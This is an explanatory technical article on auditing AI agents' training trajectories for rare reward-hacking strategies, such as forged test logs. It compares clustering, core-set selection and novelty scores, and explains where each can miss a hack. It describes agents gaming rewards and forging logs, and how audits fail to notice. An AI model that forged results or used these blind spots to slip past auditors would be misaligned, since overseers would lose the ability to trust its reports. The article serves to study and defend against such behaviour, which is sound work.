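The 20 forged logs can form a cluster if the minimum size is 10 but not if it is 50, and only if they lie closer to one another than to the honest logs around them. The minimum should be well below the size of the smallest group the auditors hope to find, because some members will fall outside the cluster. If the forgery were missing from the summaries of five forged logs, for example, only 15 would be left to form the cluster. A strategy with two or three examples will usually remain in the noise, so auditors have to read the noise as well.

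The published comparisons give little reason to prefer one algorithm for an audit. When Wang, Pham and colleagues clustered trajectories from the mathematics task at step 10, k-means with two clusters and hierarchical clustering with four both reached an F1 of 0.75, k-means with four reached 0.63, and HDBSCAN reached 0.57. But they were dividing a collection into hacks and honest work, which differs from isolating a rare group. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well on conversations, which they describe as a continuum rather than a set of separate groups. If agent trajectories also form a continuum, HDBSCAN will find few gaps between them.

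### Dividing 200 reads among 40 clusters

Suppose cluster c has n_c members, of which m_c use the new strategy, and the auditors read r_c members at random. Over all clusters, the expected number of reads that show the strategy is

Σ r_c m_c / n_c

Under proportional allocation, r_c is 1% of n_c, so the cluster sizes cancel out. In the invented example, the sum is 0.2 however the trajectories are clustered, the same as for random reading. Under equal allocation, each of the 40 clusters gets five reads, so a member of a cluster of size n has a 5/n chance of selection. That is higher than the 1% chance under random reading only in clusters smaller than 500, the average size. Equal allocation therefore moves reads from large clusters to small ones, which helps only if the new strategy is in a small cluster.

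The table compares the case where the 20 forged logs have their own cluster with the case where k-means has put them in a cluster of 2,000. A third allocation, in proportion to the square root of cluster size, is a compromise. The square-root figures assume the remaining clusters are equal in size.

| Allocation | Reads if the 20 have their own cluster | Chance of reading a forged log | Reads in the cluster of 2,000 if it absorbs them | Chance of reading a forged log |
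|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5% |
| Square root | 1 | about 100% | 10 | 10% |
| Proportional | 0.2 on average | 20% | 20 | 18% |

When the forged logs fall in the large cluster, equal allocation does worse than not clustering. The auditors would have read from every cluster and could easily believe they had covered the batch. The small cluster can contain some honest trajectories, however. If the 20 forged logs share it with about 25 honest trajectories, five random reads still have a 95% chance of including a forged log.

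More clusters make absorption less likely but leave fewer reads for each. With 200 clusters, each gets one read. An auditor who recognises a forged log only half the time has a 50% chance of finding the strategy from one read of a pure cluster, and a 97% chance from five independent reads. The trajectories that HDBSCAN labels as noise need separate treatment because there can be so many of them. If 6,000 trajectories were noise and included all 20 forged logs, five reads would have a 2% chance of including one. Giving the noise its proportional share of the reads, which is 60, would bring the chance back to 18%.

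Equal allocation also distorts estimates of how common hacks are. Five forged logs among 200 reads suggest a prevalence of 2.5%, when the true figure is 0.1%. To correct this, auditors multiply the fraction of hacks among the trajectories read in each cluster by that cluster's share of the batch, then add up the results. This works only if they chose which trajectories to read in each cluster at random.

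### Which members to read

The member nearest the centre shows what is typical of a cluster, random members show how mixed it is, and members at the edge are the most likely to belong to a smaller group that the cluster absorbed. Suppose the 20 forged logs are among the 100 members farthest from the centre of the cluster of 2,000. Reading two of those 100 would find at least one forged log with 36% probability, and reading five would raise that to 67%. If the summaries made the forged logs look ordinary, the logs would lie closer to the centre and the edge reads would miss them. A reasonable division of five reads per cluster would be one from the centre, two from the edge and two at random.

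Reading only the centre of a cluster can make it look cleaner than it is. In the coding experiments by Wang, Pham and colleagues, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the central responses in the honest cluster to be honest, depending on the checkpoint. When they instead replaced the leaked hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model still succeeded, the honest share was only 55% to 59%. They attribute the difference to the judge's tendency to overestimate honesty, though choosing the most typical responses may also have contributed. The labels were accurate enough to show which cluster was more honest, which is all their method needs, but not to justify clearing the honest cluster.

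Automatic cluster names have the same weakness. Clio's model names a cluster from 50 random summaries inside it and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. The 50 drawn from inside the cluster of 2,000 would include a forged log only 39% of the time. Even then, the model is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the summaries rather than one or two, so the name would not mention the forgery. People who checked 5,904 of Clio's assignments found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's members did not clearly belong there. The forged logs would make up only 1% of the cluster, which is less than this ordinary error.

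The nearest trajectories outside a cluster help human readers too, because they show what sets the cluster apart. The evidence for reading trajectories side by side comes from TRACE, a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues for testing how well reward hacking is detected. It has 517 trajectories, 249 of them without a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, and three software engineers reviewed them for realism and correct labels, accepting about 81%. Deshpande and colleagues showed language models one, five or ten trajectories at a time, and the best model's detection score rose from 45% to 63% with the larger sets. Most of the improvement in naming the type of hack came from increasing the set from one trajectory to five. Models also did better as the share of trajectories without a hack rose from 25% to 90% of a set.

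The experimenters assembled these sets themselves, with a chosen share of honest trajectories, instead of clustering embeddings as an audit would. The size of the benefit for human readers is unknown. Still, the result on honest examples suggests a problem with clusters that contain only one kind of trajectory. Five forged logs from one small cluster would all look alike, and none would show what a genuine log contains. Auditors can place a few similar honest trajectories from the reviewed set beside them for comparison, which takes less time than reading new ones.

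### Asking about the points that fit worst

Reading from the edges of clusters has an older and more systematic form. Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, considered an expert who can label only a few records in a very large collection. Most unusual records in such a collection are useless errors, and a few belong to small categories that the expert would want to know about. Their method fits a mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of components:

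p(x) = Σ π_j p_j(x)

Here p_j(x) is the probability density that component j gives to a record x, and π_j is that component's share of the data. Each record belongs to the component most likely to have produced it. The algorithm cycles through the components, each time showing the expert the record that fits its component worst. The expert assigns it to a known category or names a new one. The algorithm then refits the model with these labels and starts another round.

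A simple ranking by p(x) could use all the reads on one diffuse component, such as crashed runs full of garbled text, so the components take turns. Refitting helps because one discovery can lead to others. In the invented example, 40 components could each supply one trajectory per round for five rounds. If the second round turned up a forged log, refitting with the new category could separate the other 19 forged logs from the honest ones, and later reads could test whether it had.

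Pelleg and Moore reported that their method could quickly find a group of a few tens of records among hundreds of thousands, which is at least as hard as finding 20 in 20,000. Their data were numerical records from sources such as astronomy and computer networks. A mixture model is harder to fit to embeddings with thousands of dimensions, so a team would probably have to compress them first. The method also assumes that the expert recognises a new category from a single example, but an expert can mistake a forged log for a real one.

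### Clusters that nobody has reviewed

Auditors can use their past reviews to decide which clusters to read first. They add the reviewed trajectories to the new batch, cluster everything together, and compare the number of reviewed trajectories in each cluster with the number they would expect if the behaviour had always been equally common. Suppose auditors in the invented example have read 200 random trajectories at each of ten earlier checkpoints, or 2,000 in total. If a behaviour had always made up 2.5% of trajectories, they would have read about 50 examples of it. So if a cluster contains 500 trajectories from the new batch and no reviewed ones, the behaviour is almost certainly recent.

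For a cluster of 20, the expected number is only two, and there is a 14% chance of none even if the behaviour has been present at the same rate all along. A small cluster with none may therefore contain old behaviour that the auditors haven't seen before, but it is worth reading whether the behaviour is old or new.

A cluster with some reviewed members is not necessarily safe. If the forged logs are in a cluster of 2,000 that contains 200 reviewed honest trajectories, the number reviewed won't reveal them. Rating how concerning each trajectory is can help. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations this way, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its members. In clusters with high ratings and few flags, they found content the classifiers had missed, such as translations of sexually explicit text. Because 1% of a cluster's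 members may barely change its average, this comparison is better at finding a neglected cluster than a neglected part of one.

### From one hit to the whole batch

After finding one forged log, an auditor needs to find the others, including any in different clusters. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this kind of search to diagnose agents' failures. It uses two kinds of language-model agent. "Scouts" read a sample of trajectories and propose patterns, and "investigators" test each pattern against every trajectory and report how common it is. In an audit, an auditor could give the investigators the first confirmed forged log in place of a scout's proposal.

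Manglik and colleagues compared reports from *Insights Generator* with those from four statistical baselines, which used methods such as significance tests and clustering, then a single language-model call to write the report. A language-model judge preferred *Insights Generator* in all 48 comparisons. This is weaker evidence against clustering than it seems, because the baselines used 40 to 60 hand-made features rather than embeddings, and the judge assessed whole diagnostic reports, not the discovery of rare behaviour.

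Professional engineers also received reports and had 90 minutes to improve the code and prompts around an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent's success rate rose from 27.0% to 57.4% with reports from *Insights Generator*, and to 43.2% with reports from a simpler team of language-model agents. Each group had only six engineers, all using the same report. On a harder benchmark, with eight engineers per group, the scores were 20.5% with *Insights Generator* and 18.4% with the simpler team, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

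The scouts can propose only what appears in their sample. One finding that Manglik and colleagues use as an illustration covered 37.6% of all trajectories, so almost any sample would include examples of it. If a strategy appeared in only 0.1% of trajectories, scouts who read 200 at random would have an 18% chance of seeing it, the same as human auditors. Giving the scouts trajectories from every cluster instead would improve those odds if the strategy had a small cluster of its own.

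## Core-set selection: covering the space with few reads

Even if auditors read from every cluster, a forged log at the edge of a large cluster can be far from everything they read. Core-set selection uses the distances between trajectories to choose a small subset for auditors to read, so that every trajectory in the batch is close to one in the subset. The method comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples people should label so that a model can learn from fewer of them.

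### The k-center problem

Let A be the reviewed set, b the number of trajectories the auditors can read next, and d(x, y) the distance between two trajectories. The k-center problem is to find the set S of b trajectories that minimises

r(S) = max_x min_{y ∈ A ∪ S} d(x, y)

The inner minimum is the distance from trajectory x to the nearest one in the reviewed set or the new selection. The outer maximum takes the trajectory for which this distance is largest, and the result, r, is the covering radius. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a greedy algorithm instead:

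1. For every unread trajectory, compute the distance to the nearest reviewed one.
2. Choose the trajectory with the largest distance.
3. Measure the distance from this choice to every remaining trajectory, and keep it wherever it is shorter than the stored one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are b choices.

Suppose the auditors have reviewed one trajectory, at the point (0, 0), and can read two of four others:

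| Candidate | Distance at the start | After choosing (6, 6) | After choosing (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 | chosen |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | chosen | chosen |

The algorithm picks (6, 6), then (0, 5), and the covering radius falls from 8.5 to 1.2. No other pair does better here, because leaving out (6, 6) gives a radius of at least 6.1 and leaving out (0, 5) gives 5.

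In general, the greedy radius is at most twice the best possible one. To see why, suppose that after b choices some trajectory z is still at distance r from the nearest chosen or reviewed trajectory. Each choice was at least r from everything before it, since otherwise the algorithm would have chosen z instead. So z and the b choices are b + 1 trajectories at least r from one another and from the reviewed set. Take the best possible selection, with radius R. If any of the b + 1 is within R of a reviewed trajectory, r is at most R. If none is, each lies within R of one of that selection's b new centres, so two of them share a centre. Those two are at most 2R apart, so r is at most 2R.

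The last step uses the triangle inequality (going through a third point is never shorter than going directly), which not every measure of closeness satisfies. *BEACON* (2026), which starts the greedy algorithm from examples it already holds, claims the factor of two for cosine distance. *Whispering Wisely* (2026), which uses the algorithm to choose speech recordings, declines to claim it for cosine dissimilarity. Equilbey (2026) explains in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* that 1 − cos breaks the triangle inequality but √(2(1 − cos)) obeys it, and that the greedy algorithm makes the same choices with either. The factor of two therefore holds for the square-root version, which amounts to a factor of four for 1 − cos.

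The method requires a modest amount of computation. Comparing 20,000 new trajectories with 2,000 reviewed ones takes 40 million distance calculations. Making 200 choices adds about 4 million, because each round calculates distances only from the latest choice. Comparing a million new actions with 100,000 reviewed ones would take 100 billion calculations. In Sener and Savarese's test on 50,000 images, calculating the distances took 104 seconds and making 5,000 greedy choices took 2 seconds. An exact solver took another 244 seconds and produced a slightly more accurate classifier.

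### When the farthest trajectory is a crash

Suppose (6, 6) is a crashed run that left only garbled text. Then half of what the auditors read taught them nothing. Without that run, the algorithm would have chosen (0, 5) and then (1.2, 0), and the radius would have fallen to 0.2.

Once the auditors read the crash, it joins the reviewed set, and any later crash with similar text counts as covered. But garbled text often resembles no other text, even other garbled text. If the invented batch contained 200 crashes that were far from one another and farther out than the forged logs, they would use up all 200 reads. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) describes the same weakness in choosing training data for language models. Zhong and colleagues found that choosing agent actions by distance alone did worse than random reading on two of their three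 test sets.

Sener and Savarese tried to make the method more robust by letting the exact solver leave up to one point in 10,000 uncovered, which would be two trajectories in the invented batch. Auditors with dozens of crashes would need a higher limit, but a limit of 20 would also let the solver ignore every forged log, because the distances don't distinguish a useless oddity from a rare strategy. It is safer to identify crashes from exit codes and error messages, remove them before running the algorithm, and read a few of them at random in case some conceal a hack.

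### The theorem behind the method

Sener and Savarese justified core-set selection with a theorem about training a classifier on the chosen examples. The classifier's loss on an example is a number that measures how wrong its prediction is. Suppose there are n examples and C possible labels, and the labelled examples cover the whole collection with radius r. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss on all n examples differs from the average loss on the labelled ones by at most

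r(λ_loss + λ_label L C) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n)

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss never exceeds L, and that it changes by at most λ_loss per unit of distance. It also assumes that the probability of each label changes by at most λ_label per unit of distance, and that the trained classifier has zero loss on every labelled example. The proof compares each example with a labelled one at most r away. The loss is zero at the labelled example, so it can rise by at most rλ_loss over that distance. The probability of each of the C labels can also shift by up to rλ_label, and each shift can add up to rλ_label L to the expected loss. The square-root term accounts for chance in which labels the examples have.

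Sener and Savarese admitted that assuming zero training error was not entirely realistic. Equilbey shows that when labels are partly random, the proof needs the stronger assumption of zero loss for every label that a labelled example could have had. In his example, every label is a coin flip and the classifier always predicts the one label it has seen. Its training loss is zero and the radius term vanishes, but it is wrong about half the time. Human verdicts on trajectories can also vary, since one auditor may recognise a forged log that another passes.

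The method has a mixed record in its original use. Sener and Savarese found that it gave more accurate classifiers than any alternative they tried on three image datasets, but Equilbey cites several later studies in which it did not consistently beat random selection. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes greedy k-center selection as especially effective for choosing the instruction-and-answer examples used to train language models.

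Even a perfect record there would be little evidence that the method works for an audit, because the theorem limits only the average loss. In the invented example, the forged logs are 0.1% of the batch, so a classifier that got all 20 wrong would have an average loss only 0.001 × L higher than one that got them right. That error is tolerable in training, but the purpose of an audit is to find those 20 trajectories. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of labels, while the auditors are looking for a strategy that has no label yet.

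The assumption about label probabilities is also a problem, because it can make the bound too loose to be useful. In the small example, if (1, 0) is an honest run and (1.2, 0) is a forged log, the probability of the label "hack" goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.2, so λ_label is at least 5. With two labels, L = 1 and a radius of 1.2, the bound is at least 1.2 × 5 × 2 = 12, but the quantity it bounds cannot be greater than 1.

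### What a covering radius assures

An audit team can still report the radius r, meaning that every trajectory in the batch lies within r of one the team read. Anyone with the embeddings can check this claim.

It also implies that the auditors will have read an example of any new strategy that is far enough from everything else. Suppose every forged log is further than r from every trajectory that is not a forged log. Each forged log has a read trajectory within r, which must itself be a forged log, so the auditors have read at least one. This holds even if there is only one forged log, which 200 random reads would have a 1% chance of including.

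The assurance fails if a hack and an honest run lie closer together than r. In the small example, the auditors who read (6, 6) and (0, 5) can correctly report a radius of 1.2, but the unread forged log at (1.2, 0) is within that distance of the honest trajectory at (0, 0). For verdicts on read trajectories to apply to their neighbours, r must be smaller than Δ, the shortest distance between two trajectories that deserve different verdicts. Here Δ is 0.2, and the auditors could get the radius below 0.2 only by reading all four candidates.

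Equilbey measured how demanding this condition is on two collections of handwritten digits. The greedy algorithm had to label 54% of the smaller collection of 1,297 images before its radius fell below Δ. On 2,000 images from the larger collection, MNIST, it had to label 88% to 93%, depending on the distance measure. Even with distances learned from 20,000 labelled images, it had to label 88%. Trajectories may be easier or harder to separate than digits, but auditors who read 1% of a batch are unlikely to meet the condition everywhere.

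Leaving part of the batch uncovered does not avoid the problem. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, considered a rule that gives each example the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, and proved that

error rate ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Coverage is the share of examples within a chosen distance δ of a labelled one. Purity is the share of examples whose neighbours within δ all share their label. A larger δ raises coverage and lowers purity. If both were 99% in the invented batch, the rule could be wrong about as many as 2% of trajectories, or 400, and those could include all 20 forged logs.

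Auditors can measure Δ only for hacks they already know. For each one, they find the nearest honest trajectory and check whether it is more than r away. A report could then read: "No trajectory lies further than r from one we read, and 12 of our 30 known hacks were further than r from any honest run." In this invented example, an audit with radius r could have missed the other 18 hacks. New strategies may be closer to honest work than known ones are, particularly if auditors found the known ones because they stood out.

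The same algorithm can estimate how many reads a stricter radius would take. Auditors let it continue past 200 choices, without reading the extra ones, and record the radius after each. If the radius falls below a target after a certain number of choices, that many reads are enough to meet the target. Because of the factor of two, no selection could meet the target with fewer reads than the number of choices the algorithm needs to get below twice the target. On MNIST images compared pixel by pixel, Equilbey's calculation showed that no selection could bring the radius below Δ with less than 19% of the images, which would be about 3,700 reads in a batch of 20,000.

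### Covering the average trajectory

The covering radius depends on one extreme trajectory. K-medoids instead minimises the average distance from all trajectories to their nearest chosen one. Facility location, named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers, states the same aim in terms of similarity. It maximises

F(S) = Σ_i max_{j ∈ S} s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the similarity of trajectories i and j. If similarity is a constant minus distance, the two objectives choose the same set. A greedy algorithm for facility location reaches at least 63% of the best possible F, provided that no similarity is negative.

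On Equilbey's image collections, k-medoids gave lower error than random choice under every distance he tried. On MNIST, k-center left the average image farther from a labelled one than random choice did, because it chose isolated images. Sener and Savarese had found k-medoids ineffective, and suggested that it chose points in areas their initial random sample already covered well. Their version took the centres of b clusters, while Equilbey's takes account of existing labels and adds the point that most reduces the average distance to the nearest labelled point. An audit needs Equilbey's version, with the trajectories already reviewed counted as labelled from the start.

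Like k-means, though, k-medoids favours large groups. Suppose reading one forged log would reduce the distance from 20 trajectories to their nearest read trajectory by 0.3 each, a total of 6. Reading another routine trajectory might reduce that distance by only 0.01 each for 2,000 trajectories, a total of 20, so k-medoids would choose the routine one. K-center would choose the forged log if 0.3 were the largest distance remaining.

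Facility location can also choose isolated points, because a chosen point counts as covering itself perfectly. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), on selecting training data for language models, identifies this as the reason the method picks the noisiest examples. It proposes a leave-one-out version in which no point gets credit for covering itself, and shows that the 63% guarantee still holds. This would help an audit with many crashes, because a lone crash would get almost no credit, while a forged log would still get credit for covering the other 19.

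In *Distilling Visual Agents from Limited Interaction Experience*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied facility location to whole agent trajectories. They wanted a few examples for teaching a small model to navigate, with a larger model as its teacher. A language model described the situation at each decision. To compare two trajectories, they matched decisions in order so that the total similarity was as high as possible, then divided that total by the length of the longer trajectory. They prioritized trajectories that added new combinations of skill and situation, and used facility location to break ties. They chose four trajectories from 120. The first contained all 11 combinations, so facility location largely determined the other three.

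Training on those four raised the small model's success rate from 49% to 82%. In four further training runs, the success rate averaged 82.0% with the full method, 80.7% with facility location alone and 76.9% with a fixed random set of four. Choosing representative trajectories therefore helped training, but a strategy that appeared in only one of the 120 would have had little chance of being selected. A brief hack would also barely change the similarity score, as with averaged embeddings, because each step contributes only a small part of the total.

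### Determinants and density

A determinantal point process, or DPP, chooses a set at random and gives varied sets a higher probability. For sets of a fixed size, the probability is

P(S) = det(L_S) / Σ_T det(L_T)

where L_S is the table of similarities among the members of S, and the sum runs over all sets T of the same size. The determinant measures the volume that the members span, and near-duplicates span very little. If each item has similarity 1 with itself, a pair with similarity s has determinant 1 − s². That is 0.19 for s = 0.9 and 0.99 for s = 0.1, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely.

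A DPP favors extreme points less than k-center does. *PGDG* (2026), which uses a DPP to select robot trajectories, sets the similarity to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is a chosen scale. With σ = 1 in the small example, (0, 5) and the crash at (6, 6) both have almost zero similarity to the reviewed point. A DPP choosing one trajectory to go with that point would pick each of them with probability 29%, the forged log at (1.2, 0) with 22% and (1, 0) with 19%. The crash is no more likely to be picked than (0, 5), and the forged log can be picked, which would never happen with k-center.

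The practical benefit may be small. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) used a DPP to choose reference data and found only a slight improvement over uniform random sampling. Like *PGDG*, it approximated the most probable set rather than drawing one at random from the DPP. In an audit, this gives up the chance of reading less extreme trajectories.

Density-aware methods use the number of close neighbours each point has. *In Defense of Core-set* (Kim and Shin, 2022) found that image classifiers were less certain about images in sparse regions. Its method divides the collection into groups by density, runs greedy k-center selection within each, and gives smaller groups a larger share of the labels. A group's share is proportional to exp((1 − q)/τ), where q is the fraction of the collection in that group and τ controls how strongly group size affects the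 share. With τ = 1, a dense group of 15,000 trajectories would get about 75 of 200 reads and a sparse group of 5,000 would get about 125.

With 4% of one image collection labelled, Kim and Shin's method reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for ordinary core-set selection and 59.9% for random choice. With 20% labelled, the figures were 90.4%, 89.8% and 87.0%. Yehuda and colleagues recommend the opposite, choosing from dense regions, when the budget is only about one label per class. In their illustration, k-center selection picked five of 600 points, and all five were outliers. Auditors don't know how many strategies a batch contains, so they can't tell which advice fits. A tight group of 20 forged logs might count as dense, because each has 19 close neighbours.

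None of these experiments measured the discovery of an unknown strategy, so the recommendations below rest on what each method optimises.

| Method | What it tends to choose | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy k-center | Isolated trajectories | The team has removed crashes, and known hacks lie far from honest work |
| K-medoids or facility location | Typical members of large groups | The reviewed set is small and auditors need an overview |
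| Leave-one-out facility location | Members of groups, rarely lone trajectories | Isolated errors are common and hard to filter out |
| Determinantal point process | A varied batch with few near-duplicates | The batch is repetitive, and auditors also want some reads close to familiar behaviour |
| Density-aware core-set | Varied trajectories, with extra reads in sparse regions | Routine work dominates, but auditors want some reads at every density |

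## Scoring how far a trajectory lies from what has been reviewed

Unlike core-set selection, which applies to a batch as a whole, a novelty score measures how far each trajectory lies from the reviewed set. Auditors can therefore rank a batch or check a single trajectory as soon as it arrives. Most of these scores come from out-of-distribution detection, a branch of machine learning that tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. In the invented example, the reviewed set is again the 2,000 random reads from ten earlier checkpoints.

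### Distance from the reviewed trajectories

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length 1 and use the distance to the k-th nearest reference point:

s(x) = ‖x − x_(k)‖

For an audit, x_(k) is the k-th closest reviewed trajectory to x, and the score is the distance between them. Computing it requires only the trajectories' embeddings. With k = 1, one forged log that an auditor had passed as harmless would make the other 20 look familiar. With k = 10 it would not, but honest behaviour would also look new until auditors had read ten examples of it. After 2,000 random reads, most honest behaviours rarer than 0.5% would still look new, and these are the usual source of false alarms.

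Mahalanobis distance compares a trajectory with the reviewed set's overall shape instead of with individual neighbours:

MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average reviewed embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings spread in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where reviewed trajectories hardly vary. The score uses the inverse of Σ, but 2,000 trajectories are too few to estimate an invertible Σ for embeddings of 3,072 numbers. A team would have to compress the embeddings first.

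The typical failure comes from treating the reviewed trajectories as a single cluster. *Rainproof* (2022), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs to text generators, shows that generated text forms several clusters. If the reviewed trajectories fall into two groups, one for web servers and one for tax calculators, a strange trajectory halfway between them lies close to the mean μ and scores as familiar.

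Sun and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour score with Mahalanobis distance on an image classifier, setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. Averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, 29% passed as familiar under the nearest-neighbour score and 38% under Mahalanobis distance. The rate also varied much more between collections under Mahalanobis distance, from 6% to 84%, compared with 19% to 48% under the nearest-neighbour score.

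### Likelihood, prediction error and classification

A language model trained on past behaviour can score a trajectory by how surprising its text is. For a trajectory of T tokens y_1 to y_T, the average surprise is

−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Perplexity, the more familiar measure, rises and falls with this average. The model has to be trained on reviewed trajectories. Using an earlier checkpoint of the agent would avoid this training, but the checkpoint reflects the agent's past behavior, not what the auditors have read.

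Low surprise does not guarantee familiarity. Image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to such photographs, and *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) suggests that such models capture low-level statistics rather than meaning. A forged test log is short, formulaic text, so it could easily look less surprising than honest debugging. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose testing whether the likelihood is typical of familiar data, which also catches inputs that are unusually easy to predict. Averaging surprise over a whole run can also hide a short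 forgery. If a forged line has 20 tokens, each 7 units more surprising than usual, the average over a run of 100,000 tokens rises by only 0.0014.

Prediction error replaces the language model with a smaller network. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced one version to encourage reinforcement-learning agents to explore. A target network with fixed random weights turns each input into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list from past data. The score is the squared error:

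s(x) = ‖target(x) − predictor(x)‖²

The error should be small near inputs the predictor has trained on. In a test on handwritten digits, the error for a digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. The method needs many past trajectories but no labels. It typically fails because the predictor becomes accurate on new inputs too, so the signal fades over time. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this among the method's serious drawbacks. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error also has no natural unit, so a team can interpret a value of 0.3 only by comparing it with scores on known data.

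An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, gives a similar score through its reconstruction error. *AegisUI* (2026), which looks for malicious user interfaces generated by AI agents, trains one only on harmless examples and flags any input with a higher error than 95% of those examples.

The remaining approach is to train a classifier to tell the new batch from the reviewed set, and to read the trajectories it most confidently assigns to the new batch. If its probabilities are accurate, its log-odds are

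log [p_new(x) / p_reviewed(x)] + constant

where the two p's are the densities of new and reviewed trajectories around x. The classifier needs both sets, and it should score only trajectories held out of its training, since it could memorise the others. Because the score is a ratio, it is close to the density difference in the next section, and like any comparison over time it misses a strategy whose rate has not changed.

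The classifier will also use any difference it can find, even one unrelated to strategy. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that coding agents' behaviour shifts systematically with the model, the reasoning effort and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). If developers updated the scaffold between checkpoints, the classifier could separate old from new almost perfectly without learning anything about forged logs.

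Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared several of these scores on text. They added relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad background collection:

RMD(x) = MD(x) − MD_background(x)

This cancels oddities that are common in text generally. The classifier learned to distinguish text in the model's own domain from background text. For an audit, the background could be a broad collection of agent runs. The table gives the AUROC for using the model's output to recognise unfamiliar data. The news and Reddit columns are for a model that summarises BBC articles, and the legal column is for a translation model.

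| Score | CNN and Daily Mail news | Reddit stories | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Classifier | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

News from other publishers scored as slightly more familiar than the BBC's on perplexity. None of the scores marked the legal text as unfamiliar, and it shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set. An audit has the same problem when a hack uses the same words as honest work.

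### Precision at 0.1% prevalence

To turn a score into a reading list, auditors choose a cut. They can set it using the reviewed set alone, at the value that only 1% of ordinary trajectories exceed. Let p be the prevalence of the new strategy, t the share of its trajectories above the cut, and f the share of ordinary trajectories above it. The share of flagged trajectories that show the strategy is

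precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In the invented batch, a 1% cut flags about 200 honest trajectories. If it also flags half of the 20 forged logs, 10 of the 210 flagged trajectories are forged, a precision of 4.8% compared with 0.1% for random reading. Auditors who read 200 of the 210 would almost certainly see a forgery. If the cut flags only one of the 20 forged logs, 1 of the 201 flagged trajectories is forged.

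Even the weaker score selects forged logs at five times the random rate. If each forged log had an independent 5% chance of being selected, the chance of finding at least one on the list would be 64%, compared with 18% for random selection. But forged logs resemble one another, so a score that ranks one low will probably rank most of them low, and the true chance could be far below 64%.

AUROC can make a score look better than it would be in an audit, because it averages over all possible cutoffs. Suppose the scores of honest and forged trajectories follow bell curves of equal width. With a cutoff that flags 1% of honest trajectories, catching half of the forged ones requires an AUROC of 0.95. A score with an AUROC of about 0.69 would catch one in twenty.

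### Tests on policies and agent trajectories

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to detect reward hacking as an anomaly. They gave agents nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a video game. With five of the rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective. In four of those cases, performance dropped abruptly when the model passed a certain size and adopted a new strategy. In one traffic simulation, the reward was average speed and the true objective was a short commute. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the others, while larger models raised the average speed by stopping the car on the ramp permanently, leaving its passengers stuck.

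Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify the bad agents by comparing them with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized model with acceptable behaviour. At regular steps in a run, the detector measured how differently the two agents would act in the same situation, then took the average or the range of these differences. Neither summary was reliable. With one distance measure, the range did better than the average on the pandemic task (AUROC 0.88 against 0.60) but worse on one traffic task (0.57 against 0.75). Each of the three reported detectors fell below 0.60 on at least one task. These estimates are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 agents. The detectors also scored whole agents, so they could flag a checkpoint as suspicious without showing which trajectories to read.

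The abrupt changes matter for an audit because earlier checkpoints may show no sign of them. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the step at which detectable hacking became dominant in coding models varied substantially between training recipes, and even between repeated runs, and could not be predicted from the initial rate of hacking alone.

Standard novelty scores have done poorly on language-model agents' trajectories. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into valid plans, such as closing the music app halfway through a request for new releases. He averaged each plan's step embeddings and applied three detectors that need no labelled anomalies. An isolation forest, which measures how few random splits separate a point from the rest, reached an F1 score of 0.53. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around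 normal data, reached 0.55, and a type of autoencoder reached 0.69.

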